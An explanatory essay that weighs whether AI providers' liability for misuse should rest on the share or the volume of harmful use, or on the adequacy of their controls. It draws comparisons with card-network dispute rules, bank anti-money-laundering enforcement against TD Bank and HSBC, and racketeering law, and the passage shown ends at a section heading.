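# Should AI developers' liability for misuse depend on the share or the volume of harmful use?

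## Share, volume and controls: what the three standards ask

People use AI services to write letters and fix computer programs, but some also use them to forge nude photographs, write malware or run frauds. The law already holds those users responsible. Lawmakers and courts have not yet settled when the provider should also be liable. A provider is a company that develops an AI model and offers it as a service or releases it for download. One difficulty is that a large provider can contribute to more harm than a small company whose customers use its service almost entirely for harm, even if almost none of the large provider's traffic is harmful.

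A harmful use is one use of a service that contributes to an unlawful or seriously damaging act. The share of harmful use is the number of harmful uses divided by the total number of uses. The volume is the number of harmful uses in a stated period, or the total harm or money involved. A share standard bases a provider's liability on the share of harmful use, while a volume standard bases it on the volume, regardless of total use.

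### Four invented providers

Provider A runs an app that turns photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. Provider B runs a general assistant like those that hundreds of millions of people use. Provider C sells a specialist coding service. Provider D has released an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run on their own machine, so D never sees the requests and nobody can count them. The unit in the table is one request.

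| Provider | Uses a month | Share harmful | Harmful uses a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, undressing-image app | 100,000 | 80% | 80,000 |
| B, general assistant | 10 billion | 0.001% | 100,000 |
| C, specialist coding service | 1 million | 2% | 20,000 |
| D, open-weight model | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Of the three countable providers, A has the highest share of harmful use and B has by far the lowest. A's share is 80,000 times B's. An inspector reading B's traffic at random would find, on average, about one harmful request in 100,000. But B has the highest volume of harmful use of the three, and is involved in more harmful acts every month than A.

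Share and volume can also change independently. If B doubles its business and its users behave as before, its volume rises to 200,000 while its share stays at 0.001%. If A's owner adds the undressing feature to a photo editor with 9.9 million harmless edits a month, the share drops from 80% to 0.8%, but just as many people find fake nudes of themselves circulating.

The share and the volume of harmful use are both hard to interpret unless the unit is stated. B's 100,000 harmful requests could come from 100,000 people who each made one, or from 500 accounts that each made 200. One of C's 20,000 could have produced a phishing page that fooled nobody, and another the program that emptied a company's bank account. Counting requests, accounts, victims or dollars will often rank the same providers differently.

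In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in real photographs. The New York Times (2026) found that Grok had posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days and conservatively estimated that at least 41% of them, or 1.8 million, contained sexualized imagery of women. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sampled 20,000 images, of which software classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualized. Scaling that up to all of the roughly 4.6 million images gives 3,002,712.

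So a general-purpose chatbot can have a high share and a high volume of harmful use at once, at least if the unit is an image posted on X. The same images would be a smaller share of all the questions people asked Grok in those days, but their volume would be unchanged. The count of harmful images is also uncertain. Engadget pointed out in *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* that the Center did not look at the prompts, so its total includes both photographs of real people altered without their consent and images Grok generated from text descriptions. "Sexualized" is a wider category than "unlawful", so a rule that counted all sexualized images would overstate harmful use by an unknown amount.

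### The controls standard

A legislature can also adopt a controls standard, which makes liability depend on whether the provider ran adequate systems to find and stop harmful use, not on how much harmful use occurred. B could have 100,000 harmful uses a month and owe nothing if it screened requests, closed abusive accounts and acted on complaints, while a company with fifty harmful uses and no such systems could be liable for all of them. Someone must still decide what "adequate" means, and that decision tends to involve the numbers again, since one way to judge a filter is by how much harmful use gets past it.

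One scheme can combine all three standards. The card network Visa runs such a scheme by contract for merchants and the banks that process their payments. Visa (2025) adds up a merchant's fraud reports and customer disputes on sales where no card is physically present, and divides the total by the number of settled transactions. In the United States, Canada, the European Union and the Asia-Pacific region, a merchant has counted as "excessive" since April 2026 if that ratio is at least 1.5% and the monthly count of frauds and disputes is at least 1,500. Merchants that meet both thresholds must put risk controls in place. A shop with 50 disputes on 100 sales is not "excessive" because its count is too low, and neither is a retailer with 10,000 disputes on a million sales, because its ratio is only 1%.

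Visa's double test exempts small merchants that have a bad month and large merchants with an ordinary rate of disputes. That makes sense for a card network, which wants to find the merchants that are out of line with the rest. The test is less obviously right where each harmful use has a victim, because the large retailer's 10,000 disputes are just as real even though they are only 1% of its sales.

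### The legal ideas behind a claim

A provider can face civil suits, criminal prosecution and regulatory enforcement. In a civil case the injured person sues, usually for money. Most civil claims over AI misuse would fall under tort law, which imposes on everyone a general duty to take reasonable care not to harm other people or their property (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). In a criminal case the state prosecutes and can seek punishment, including prison for individuals. Under regulation, a statute or an agency sets safety duties in advance, and a company that breaches them can be fined even if nobody has been harmed.

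Liability is also either direct or secondary. People are directly liable for wrongs they commit themselves, while secondary liability is legal responsibility for someone else's wrong. If a user of A's app makes a fake nude of a classmate and posts it, the user is directly liable and A might be secondarily liable for helping. (It is debatable whether a provider is only a helper when its own model draws the picture.) A provider can also be directly liable for its own carelessness, even when the harm comes through a user's crime. Van der Merwe and his co-authors give the example of a company that releases a general-purpose model without checking how people might misuse it or having reasonably effective safeguards. A criminal then uses the model to build a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. They think the company is plausibly liable under existing American law, though they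 expect the states to differ.

Much depends on the defendant's state of mind. A person acts with intent when the harmful result is their purpose, and with knowledge when they are aware of the facts that make the conduct wrongful. Recklessness means consciously disregarding a serious risk. Negligence requires no guilty mind. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the standard Californian jury instruction, which defines negligence as "the failure to use reasonable care to prevent harm". These distinctions matter for B, which has 100,000 harmful uses. Its managers know statistically that people are using the service to commit crimes, but they do not know which requests are involved, and they would prefer that there were no such requests.

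Criminal liability usually requires more than that state of mind. The main form of secondary liability in criminal law is aiding and abetting. According to Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide for practising lawyers, American prosecutors must prove that the defendant intentionally took an active step to further the crime, and did so with the purpose of seeing it succeed. Knowledge combined with indifference is generally not enough. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), a study of German law, finds that liability is harder to establish for an original developer than for an outsider who modifies its model, because the developer is further removed from the user who commits the offence. D is in the original developer's position whenever a stranger removes the safeguards from its model.

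Strict liability does not depend on fault. Someone who stores explosives in a town must pay for the damage if they explode, however careful that person was. The European Union has moved some way in this direction for AI. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) notes that the EU's revised Product Liability Directive classes software, including AI systems, as a product and treats AI providers as manufacturers, who can owe compensation without proof of negligence. The claimant must still show a defect, and it is far from obvious that a coding model is defective because it was useful to a thief. Ramakrishnan writes that in the United States, ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

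### Paying for every misuse, or only for carelessness

Strict liability for misuse would work much like a volume standard, since the provider would pay more with each harmful use, whatever precautions it took. The forum essay *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* argues for something close to this, on the grounds that any one user can be careful on any one occasion, but some users will sometimes be careless, and only the designer can prevent misuse in the aggregate. If designers usually bear the cost, they will work on safety in proportion to how bad the misuse is and how often it happens.

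Ramakrishnan thinks a general rule like this is far too broad. He imagines one model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to rob a crypto wallet, and another that makes sending e-mail so efficient that a malware peddler reaches many more victims. Few people would make the developer pay in either case. His deeper objection is that a general-purpose model brings large benefits to people who never pay the developer for them. A developer that must pay for all the harm its model causes but collects only part of the benefits will withhold useful abilities, such as answering frankly about safe doses of a medicine. Defenders of strict liability reply that the state could subsidize the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan doubts that any subsidy could be fine-grained enough to change what a model will answer on a particular subject, and he seems to be right.

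The disagreement can also be understood through a distinction from the economics of liability between care, which is how safely someone does something, and activity, which is how much of it they do. Ramakrishnan uses the textbook example of a truck driver who takes a much longer road to the grocery store because it is prettier. Every extra mile adds some risk to pedestrians, but a driver who keeps to the speed limit is not negligent, and few judges would let a jury find otherwise. Strict liability would make the driver weigh the view against the risk. A controls standard, like negligence, looks at care. If B screens its traffic as well as anyone could and then grows tenfold, harmful use may also grow tenfold without B doing anything wrong under that standard.

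The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law has a fundamental gap, because a court cannot find a developer careless if no known precaution would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing a dangerous model can itself be negligent, just as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to take. This answer works for a model that should never have been released, but it applies less well to B, whose product is worth having and has many harmful uses because so many people use it.

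For very large harms, however, negligence may give a developer more reason to be careful than strict liability does. Ramakrishnan supposes a developer worth less than a trillion dollars that can release a model in either of two ways. One carries a 1% risk of a trillion dollars of damage. The other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of five trillion. Under strict liability, the developer has no reason to choose the safer release, since either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer had been careful, which might save it from bankruptcy.

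### Three jobs for a number

A legal rule can use the share or the volume of harmful use for three purposes. Arguments about which to count often go wrong because the two sides have different purposes in mind.

Texas requires commercial websites to verify their visitors' ages if more than one-third of their material is sexual material harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld the law in June 2025, as the Congressional Research Service reported in *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025). Justice Kagan's dissent described the law as "triggered by the amount" of explicit expression on a site, but strictly the trigger is the share. A large social network can hold far more such material than a small pornographic site and still fall outside the law, because that material makes up less than a third of its content. The majority found it reasonable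 for Texas to think sites with a higher proportion less suitable for children. The law thus uses share to decide which sites must run a control, the age check.

The share or volume of harmful use can instead serve as evidence of what the defendant wanted, knew or neglected. Share is the natural evidence of purpose. A Just Security guide contrasts Backpage, a classified-advertising site whose managers shaped the business around prostitution advertisements, with FedEx, which prosecutors charged in 2014 with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies. Several Backpage executives were convicted, while prosecutors dropped the FedEx case four days into the trial. The guide suggests it mattered that the pharmacy parcels were a small fraction of FedEx's business, and predicts that courts will draw some inference if a "substantial portion" of an AI service's users are breaking the law. The prosecutors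 never explained why they dropped the FedEx case, and the judge had other doubts about it, so the guide's explanation is an inference.

Volume is better evidence of recklessness or carelessness. Just Security also discusses *People v. Knoller*, a California case about a woman whose two dogs killed a neighbour. She had kept walking them without muzzles despite repeated warnings and about 30 earlier incidents in which they were out of control or threatened people and other dogs. The state's supreme court held that the test was whether she was aware of endangering life. Under that test, it would not have helped her that most of the walks passed without incident.

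Finally, a number can determine the size of the penalty once something else has established liability. Visa's scheme charges by count. A merchant placed in the program for an excessive ratio pays 8 dollars for each dispute or transaction reported as fraud, so 1,500 of them cost 12,000 dollars, according to *Update to the Visa Acquirer Monitoring Program (VAMP)*, a notice from the payments company Checkout.com. Compensation in tort also grows with the number of victims and the size of their losses. Of the three uses of a number, this is the only one that doesn't require knowing the total. Nobody can say what share of D's use is harmful, or how many harmful uses there are, but a court that found D negligent could still add up the losses of the people who sued.

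## How bank enforcement treats laundered money: amounts, shares and failed controls

A large bank is in much the same position as provider B. It moves trillions of dollars, nearly all of it legitimate, but some of it comes from drug sales, fraud or bribery. Money laundering means passing criminal proceeds through accounts and companies until their origin is hard to trace. The United States has required banks to help police laundering since Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970. The rules are mostly a controls standard, though amounts also matter, chiefly in determining when a bank must file a report and how large a penalty can be. The share of dirty money hardly matters for an American bank, but it does matter when the Treasury considers cutting a foreign firm off from the American financial system.

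### What a bank has to do

The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, administers the Act. Every bank must run a programme against money laundering. FinCEN (2026) describes its four traditional "pillars": internal policies and controls, a compliance officer, continuing staff training, and independent testing of whether the programme works.

The bank must also verify a new customer's identity and, if the customer is a company, identify the people who own or control it. In February 2026, FinCEN stopped requiring banks to collect the owners' details again whenever the same company opened another account, and on 17 November it proposed writing that change into its rules. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), the proposal would also stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer number in place of an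 owner's Social Security number. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

Monitoring depends on customer checks, because a bank can only recognize an odd transaction if it knows what the customer normally does. Forty thousand dollars a week in cash is ordinary for a supermarket but strange for a dentist. Banks run software that compares transactions with set patterns, called scenarios, and staff look into whatever it flags.

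Banks file two kinds of report with FinCEN. They must file a currency transaction report for any cash deposit or withdrawal of more than $10,000, however innocent. A suspicious activity report requires judgment. eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions* requires one if a transaction, or several added together, involves at least $5,000 and the bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that something is wrong. For instance, the money may come from crime, or the transaction may have no apparent lawful purpose and no reasonable explanation. The bank has 30 days to file after it detects the facts, or 60 if it has no suspect yet, and it may not tell the customer about the report. Because "reason to suspect" is enough, a bank that ignored warning signs can break the rule even if nobody there suspected anything.

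Both thresholds are absolute amounts, the same for a village bank as for the largest bank in the country. They determine only when a control applies, and crossing one doesn't make anybody liable for laundering. A customer who deposits $10,001 from selling a car has done nothing wrong, and neither has the bank, provided it files the form.

The reporting thresholds are also old. In June 2026 two Republican chairmen on the House Financial Services Committee (2026) complained to FinCEN that the cash threshold had not changed in over fifty years and that the $5,000 threshold dates from the 1990s. Inflation makes a fixed threshold stricter every year because more ordinary transactions exceed it. A Senate bill would raise the two thresholds to $30,000 and $10,000 and adjust them for inflation every five years, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Senators propose raising BSA reporting thresholds*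 (2025). FinCEN's director, Andrea Gacki, said in July 2026 that Treasury officials might raise them (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). FinCEN can also lower a threshold where it expects more crime. In parts of Texas and New Mexico, cheque cashers, money transmitters and similar businesses must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more until March 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026).

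### A heavier penalty above $100,000

Willfully breaking these rules can be a crime. Section 5322 of title 31 of the U.S. Code sets the ordinary maximum at a fine of $250,000 and five years in prison. Subsection (b) raises the maximum to $500,000 and ten years if the offender was breaking another federal law at the same time, or if the violation was part of "a pattern of any illegal activity" involving more than $100,000 in twelve months.

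The $100,000 test is a volume threshold. It applies only after prosecutors have proved a willful violation, so it makes an existing offence more serious rather than creating a new one. It is also far too low to distinguish one large bank's failures from another's. A single laundering network moved more than $470 million through TD Bank in a little over three years, or about $100,000 every six hours.

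The other penalties in section 5322 depend on days, branches, transaction amounts or profits, and no penalty in the section depends on what fraction of a bank's business was criminal. Some violations count as a separate offence for each day they continue and each branch where they occur. For certain failures involving foreign banks and private banking, the fine is at least twice the amount of the transaction, up to $1 million. Since 2021, a convicted offender has also had to pay a fine equal to the profit from the violation.

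### TD Bank and the unmonitored 92%

In October 2024 TD Bank, then the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty and agreed to pay almost $1.89 billion to settle the Justice Department's investigation. According to IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the bank's executives for years enforced what they called a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets were not to rise from year to year even as profits and risks grew. From 2014 until late 2022 the bank added no new scenarios to its monitoring software. Regulators and the bank's own auditors repeatedly raised concerns, and employees told each other the bank was an "easy target".

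The bank had also deliberately excluded many transactions from its automatic monitoring, including most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries wages and bill payments. As a result, 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, went unmonitored between 1 January 2018 and 12 April 2024.

Three laundering networks used TD Bank. The first deposited more than $470 million in cash into accounts in other people's names, and gave bank employees over $57,000 in gift cards so that they would keep processing the deposits. The second, a jewellery business, moved nearly $120 million through shell accounts before the bank reported it. The third moved about $39 million by depositing money in the United States and withdrawing it from cash machines in Colombia. Five bank employees conspired with this network and issued dozens of cards.

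The official total for the three networks is more than $670 million, but the individual amounts add up to only about $629 million, possibly because the $39 million covers only part of the Colombian network's business. *Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks* ties that figure to the accounts the five employees opened.

Dividing $670 million by $18.3 trillion gives roughly 0.004%, or one dollar in about 27,000. This figure is very rough, partly because the periods differ. The Justice Department's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A* dates the $670 million to 2019–2023, while the gap in monitoring began a year earlier and ended later. Some of the laundered money also arrived as cash over the counter and may not belong in the unmonitored total. More importantly, the $670 million includes only the laundering that investigators found, and the true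 amount could be many times higher because the bank left most of its transactions unmonitored. But even if it were a hundred times higher, the share would still be under 0.4%, well below the 1.5% at which Visa starts to classify a merchant's disputes as excessive.

The 92% is the part of TD Bank's transaction volume that no automatic check covered, not the part that was criminal. Nearly all of it was probably wages, rent and groceries. The bank's offence was leaving those transactions unmonitored, and it could still have been guilty of willfully failing to maintain an anti-money-laundering programme if no launderer had ever noticed the gap. A bank that monitored everything properly and still missed $670 million in laundered money might have committed no offence. FinCEN accepts that "it is not possible" for a bank to detect and report every potentially illicit transaction.

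The guilty pleas reflect this. TD Bank admitted conspiring to fail to maintain an adequate programme and to fail to file accurate cash reports, both failures of control. It also admitted conspiring to launder money. Argentieri, who headed the Justice Department's criminal division, said the bank was pleading guilty to laundering because its inadequate programme had allowed insiders to facilitate a major scheme. She was referring to the five employees and their $39 million, although the cash network moved twelve times as much. The laundering charge apparently depended on what the employees knew and did rather than on the amount. American law generally holds a company responsible for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit.

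The Justice Department cited the hundreds of millions of dollars in laundering transactions that the bank had processed as one reason for the terms of the settlement, and it's hard to imagine a penalty on this scale if investigators had found only a few thousand. However, the fine does not seem to have been a percentage of the laundered money. Argentieri called it a "historic daily BSA fine", which suggests that prosecutors counted the days on which the bank had no adequate programme.

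### HSBC, twelve years earlier

HSBC's case was similar but involved a larger known sum. The Justice Department announced a settlement with the British bank in December 2012. From 2006 to 2009, HSBC's American arm put Mexico in its lowest risk category, so it failed to monitor more than $670 billion in wire transfers from HSBC's Mexican affiliate and more than $9.4 billion in banknotes bought from it. Drug traffickers, including the Sinaloa cartel, laundered at least $881 million through the American arm. At some Mexican branches, they deposited cash in boxes made to fit the tellers' windows.

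That $881 million is about 0.13% of the unmonitored wires. This comparison has the same weaknesses as TD Bank's, since the numerator includes only what investigators found, and not all of it moved by wire. Still, the share is about 35 times TD Bank's.

HSBC had a larger known sum of laundered money than TD Bank and a much higher ratio, but it fared better. It forfeited $1.256 billion and paid $665 million in civil penalties, but prosecutors agreed to defer the charges and eventually drop them if the bank reformed, so it was never convicted. Those charges concerned its control programme, its checks on its own foreign affiliates and its dealings with countries under American sanctions, and none was for laundering. TD Bank pleaded guilty to a laundering conspiracy and paid the Justice Department more. Enforcement policy changed between the two cases, so the comparison doesn't prove much, but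 the involvement of TD Bank's own employees explains the result better than the volume or share of laundered money does.

Recent penalties look similar. In July 2026 New York's financial regulator fined Swedbank $50 million for withholding information from an investigation. Morrison Foerster points out that the penalty was not for the bank's record on laundering. In August FinCEN fined the broker UBS Financial Services $125 million for willful violations. The firm had already paid $14.5 million in an earlier FinCEN case.

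### Where the share of dirty money counts

Section 5318A of title 31 of the U.S. Code also lets the Treasury order American banks to take special measures against foreign countries, foreign financial institutions and types of account that it has reasonable grounds to consider "of primary money laundering concern". These measures range from keeping extra records to closing the correspondent accounts that a foreign bank uses to make and receive payments in dollars, and losing those accounts can ruin the bank.

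Subsection (c) lists what the Treasury must consider before making such a finding. For a foreign institution, the list includes how far people use it to launder money and how far they use it for "legitimate business purposes", but it gives no percentage. The second factor could mean the legitimate share of the firm's business or the amount of legitimate business. These measures can lead to different conclusions, because a bank that pays the wages of a million people does a great deal of legitimate business even if half the money passing through it is dirty. Under either reading, the Treasury has to consider the honest customers as well as the criminals, which section 5322 does not require of a court.

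FinCEN used this power against Huione Group, a Cambodian conglomerate that ran a payments company and an online marketplace popular with scammers. In May 2025 it announced that Huione had laundered at least $4 billion between August 2021 and January 2025, including at least $37 million that North Korean hackers had stolen. In October it issued a final rule barring American banks from keeping correspondent accounts for the group. Its published case therefore relied heavily on volume, although the statute also required it to consider any lawful payments business the group did.

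The Treasury relied more openly on share when it imposed sanctions on SUEX, a small cryptocurrency exchange with offices in Russia, in September 2021. It said that over 40% of SUEX's known transaction history was associated with illicit actors, and that the exchange had handled the proceeds of at least eight kinds of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The sanctions forbid Americans to deal with the firm. The presidential order that authorized them covers malicious cyber activity and has no 40% threshold, so the percentage was evidence of what sort of business SUEX was. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis estimated that SUEX had received over $160 million in bitcoin from ransomware gangs, scammers and dark-web markets.

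| Firm | Known illicit money | Known share | American response |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD Bank | over $670 million | about 0.004% of unmonitored volume | guilty pleas, $1.89 billion, outside monitor |
| HSBC | at least $881 million | about 0.13% of unmonitored Mexican wires | deferred prosecution, $1.92 billion, outside monitor |
| SUEX | over $160 million, in bitcoin alone | over 40% of known transactions | a ban on all dealings with Americans |

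The three shares have different denominators, so only the large gap between SUEX and the banks is meaningful. As far as anyone knows, SUEX handled the least illicit money of the three, yet it received the most drastic treatment. This is understandable, because cutting off an exchange also stops its honest business, and SUEX had relatively little. Cutting off TD Bank would have stopped millions of people from paying their rent, when better monitoring could have reduced the crimes. The Treasury needs to know the share at least roughly when a remedy affects every customer, but the share matters much less when the remedy is to repair the controls, because honest customers keep their accounts.

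The 40% also depends on the word "known", because analysts trace cryptocurrency by working out who controls which addresses and have to leave out transactions they cannot attribute. The true share was higher than 40% if criminals hide their addresses better than other people do, and lower if analysts looked hardest at addresses they already suspected.

### The 2026 proposal: "significant or systemic" failures

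A controls standard leaves open how bad a failure must be before the authorities act. In April 2026, FinCEN proposed an answer for banks that distinguishes between establishing a programme, which means designing one with all the required parts, and maintaining it, which means carrying out that design "in all material respects". FinCEN could still act against any failure to establish a programme. But once a bank has properly established one, FinCEN and the other federal bank regulators would take enforcement or significant supervisory action under the programme rule only for a "significant or systemic" failure to carry it out, not for isolated or technical lapses.

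Suppose a bank's policy requires staff to review every alert within a month, and they miss the deadline for a dozen alerts out of ten thousand. Under the proposal, this would presumably be an isolated lapse. If the bank had cut its staff so far that alerts sat unread for a year, and managers had ignored the backlog, the failure would be systemic. FinCEN's examples of what could count as systemic include ignored warnings, inadequate resources and a monitoring system that fails "to capture material volumes or types of transactions". Volume here means all the transactions that nobody checked, whether legitimate or criminal.

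TD Bank would probably still have faced enforcement under the proposal. Leaving 92% of transaction volume unmonitored is a clear case of failing to capture material volumes. The bank also introduced new services, such as the payment network Zelle, without making sure its monitoring covered them. FinCEN says a bank that fails to update its programme after a significant change in its risks may no longer have a properly established programme, in which case the higher bar for enforcement would not protect it. The bank could not have defended itself by pointing out that only 0.004% of the money was known to be dirty, because the proposal's test is whether the programme's failure was isolated, not whether the crime was rare.

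Cases between the extremes are harder to judge because "significant" has no numerical threshold and FinCEN proposes to give banks wide discretion over how they rank their own risks. According to Paul, Weiss, a law firm, FinCEN "does not contemplate regulatory second-guessing" of a bank's reasonable decisions about allocating resources. A bank that sincerely but wrongly rated a line of business as low risk, as HSBC's American arm rated Mexico, might argue that its programme was reasonably designed at the time. But FinCEN says a bank cannot keep treating a risk as low once its own tests show it is high. It also warns against "paper programs" that formally meet the requirements but catch nobody, so examiners would still have to look at what the controls achieve.

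Another change would require regulators acting under authority delegated by FinCEN to give it 30 days' notice before a significant supervisory action against a bank, and to consider its advice. FinCEN would have to weigh factors such as whether the bank had provided highly useful information to law enforcement and whether it was making effective use of new tools, including AI. The limit on enforcement would protect only banks, not the casinos, brokers and money transmitters that the Act also covers.

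The proposal is not yet law. The comment period closed on 9 June 2026, and the Federal Reserve, which had not joined the other bank regulators in April, issued a matching proposal in July. In late October, Morrison Foerster still described the rules as proposed, and no final rule seems to have appeared by early December. If FinCEN adopts its version unchanged, the rule will take effect twelve months after it is issued.

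### Too many reports and too few customers

Punishing banks for what they miss gives them a reason to report too much. Előd Takáts, an economist, modelled this in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2007), a working paper for the International Monetary Fund. In his model, a bank can see its customers' transactions and judge how suspicious each one is. The government sees only the transactions the bank reports, can investigate only some of them, and cannot check how suspicious the bank found them. It fines the bank if an unreported transaction turns out to be laundering. Reporting an innocent customer costs the bank little more than the paperwork.

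In a simplified version of the model with invented numbers, a report costs the bank $50 in staff time and the fine for a missed laundering transaction is $5,000. The bank saves money by reporting any transaction with more than a 1% chance of being laundering, because 1% of $5,000 is $50. If the government raises the fine to $500,000, the bank will report anything with more than a 0.01% chance. Investigators then receive many more reports, most of them about innocent people, and have more trouble finding the ones that matter. A bank that reported every transaction would give the government no information about which ones were suspicious. Takáts argued that fines can therefore be too high as well as too low, and suggested lowering them and charging banks a fee for each report. He also found that American reporting data fitted the model.

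Many of the reports that banks file go unread. According to the House Financial Services Committee letter, banks and other financial institutions filed about 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports in 2025. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2024 that law enforcement had looked at only 5.4% of cash reports. According to the letter, 4% of suspicious activity reports lead to any follow-up, but this figure comes from a 2018 study by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks.

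These numbers are weaker evidence for Takáts's theory than the letter's complaint about "defensive reporting" implies. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so a bank that files millions of these reports is only obeying the rule, and the obvious remedy is a higher threshold. Only suspicious activity reports involve the kind of choice he modelled. A low rate of follow-up could mean that banks are reporting out of fear, that the police are short of staff, or that laundering is rare and even a good filter raises many false alarms. Reports that lead to no inquiry individually can still be useful in bulk. According to Morrison Foerster, FinCEN analysed 33,904 reports about overseas cryptocurrency investment scams and identified about $12.7 billion in suspicious activity.

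Banks can also protect themselves by getting rid of customers. If a money-transfer shop that sends migrants' wages home earns its bank $3,000 a year but costs $5,000 to monitor properly, the bank will close the account even if it believes the owner is honest. In a 2018 report, the Government Accountability Office estimated from a survey that 80% of banks along the Mexican border had closed accounts between 2014 and 2016 for reasons connected with money-laundering risk. Some of those customers may well have been criminals, so we can't tell from this figure how many closures were unjustified.

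A pure volume standard would probably make this worse, since every laundered dollar would cost the bank money however good its monitoring was. Under a controls standard, the bank can keep a risky customer if it monitors that customer closely, examiners accept the monitoring as adequate, and the account earns enough to pay for it. FinCEN hopes its proposal will encourage banks to judge customers case by case instead of refusing entire categories of them. Deciding to close an account does not always stop money from moving through it, either. TD Bank let more than $5 billion pass through accounts after it had decided to close them. FinCEN also warns that customers who lose their accounts may turn to services outside the regulated system, where illicit finance is harder to detect. Similarly, users whom an AI provider turns away can download an open-weight model that nobody monitors.

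## How racketeering law separates a criminal business from a lawful one that commits crimes

Congress passed the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO) in October 1970, mainly to target the Mafia, which was using money from gambling, drugs and loan sharking to take over lawful companies. RICO sets no minimum share of a business's activity that must be criminal, so nobody has to prove what the share was. The law covers a gang that does nothing but rob pharmacies, and it can also cover a telephone company that bribes officials.

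### An enterprise, its affairs and a pattern

RICO creates four offences. The main one bars anyone employed by or associated with an enterprise from conducting its affairs, or taking part in conducting them, "through a pattern of racketeering activity". The enterprise must affect interstate or foreign commerce, as almost any online business does.

The U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* defines each term broadly. An enterprise can be an individual, a company or any group of people "associated in fact". Racketeering activity means any crime on a long list that includes murder, bribery, extortion, wire fraud, criminal copyright infringement, biological weapons offences and the sexual exploitation of children. A pattern "requires at least two acts" from the list, the last committed within ten years of an earlier one, not counting time in prison.

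Many harmful uses of AI are not on racketeering law's list of crimes. Fake nudes of adults are not listed as such, although some might be covered as obscene matter, and a user who demands money to keep a picture private commits extortion, which is listed. Online scammers usually commit wire fraud, which is also listed. So the customers of Provider A, the undressing app with an 80% share of harmful use, might commit fewer listed crimes than those of Provider B, the general assistant with a 0.001% share.

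The other three offences are investing racketeering income in an enterprise, using racketeering to gain or keep control of one, and conspiring to do any of these things. The U.S. Code section that sets out the four offences contains only one percentage, in an exemption for certain investors who end up with less than 1% of a class of a company's shares.

Offenders face up to 20 years in prison, or life if the underlying crime carries a life sentence, and they forfeit their interest in the enterprise. An owner who ran an otherwise honest company through bribery could lose their entire stake, though the constitutional ban on excessive fines sets some limit. Private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses if the crimes harmed their business or property.

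### The firm that was 90 percent criminal

Novia Turkette led a group that dealt in drugs, burned buildings for the insurance money and bribed police officers. A jury convicted him on nine counts, including conspiracy under RICO. The federal appeals court in Boston overturned the convictions because it thought Congress had meant RICO only to protect lawful businesses from racketeers. That reading created a share standard in reverse, since RICO could apply to a business with some honest trade but not to a wholly criminal group like Turkette's.

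At the U.S. Supreme Court's oral argument in *United States v. Turkette* in April 1981, a justice asked how the appeals court's rule would treat a firm with a lawful-looking front, such as a trucking line, that was 75 or 90 percent engaged in murder for hire, arson for hire, extortion and loan sharking. Mark Levy, the government's lawyer, replied that nobody could know, because Congress had never defined a legitimate enterprise. When the justice asked if he thought the proportion was irrelevant, Levy said yes, because RICO covered both legitimate and illegitimate enterprises. He said that arguing over degrees of legitimacy would "complicate and protract RICO trials" and had nothing to do with Congress's aim of eradicating organized crime.

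Turkette's lawyer, John Wall, wanted prosecutors to use RICO "like a scalpel, rather than a meat cleaver". He argued that the enterprise in the statute is always the racketeer's victim, and that Congress wanted to protect only lawful enterprises. One justice objected that a large gang could take over a neighbourhood numbers game, and the victim would then be an illegal business.

In June, the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the government by eight votes to one. It observed that Congress could have excluded criminal groups by adding the word "legitimate" to its definition of an enterprise. The appeals court's reading would have left a ring of drug dealers immune from RICO as long as it "did not deviate from the criminal path". The opinion does not discuss the trucking line, but because RICO covers lawful and criminal enterprises alike, courts don't need to work out what percentage of an enterprise's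 activity is criminal.

An enterprise's lawful business can still affect a court's choice of remedy. A judge in a civil RICO case may order an enterprise to dissolve, but only while "making due provision for the rights of innocent persons". The Treasury must likewise consider honest customers before it cuts a foreign bank off from the dollar.

The government must also prove, separately from the crimes, that an enterprise exists, by showing an ongoing organization whose members work as a continuing unit. At the oral argument a justice imagined two men who rob a bakery, do not meet again for eight years, and then rob another. Levy accepted that RICO would not apply, because no organization connected the two robberies. For the same reason, 100,000 strangers who misuse B in a month are not an enterprise just because they use the same chatbot. B itself is an enterprise because it is a company,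 but a prosecutor would still have to show that somebody ran it by committing crimes.

### Bribery at a telephone company

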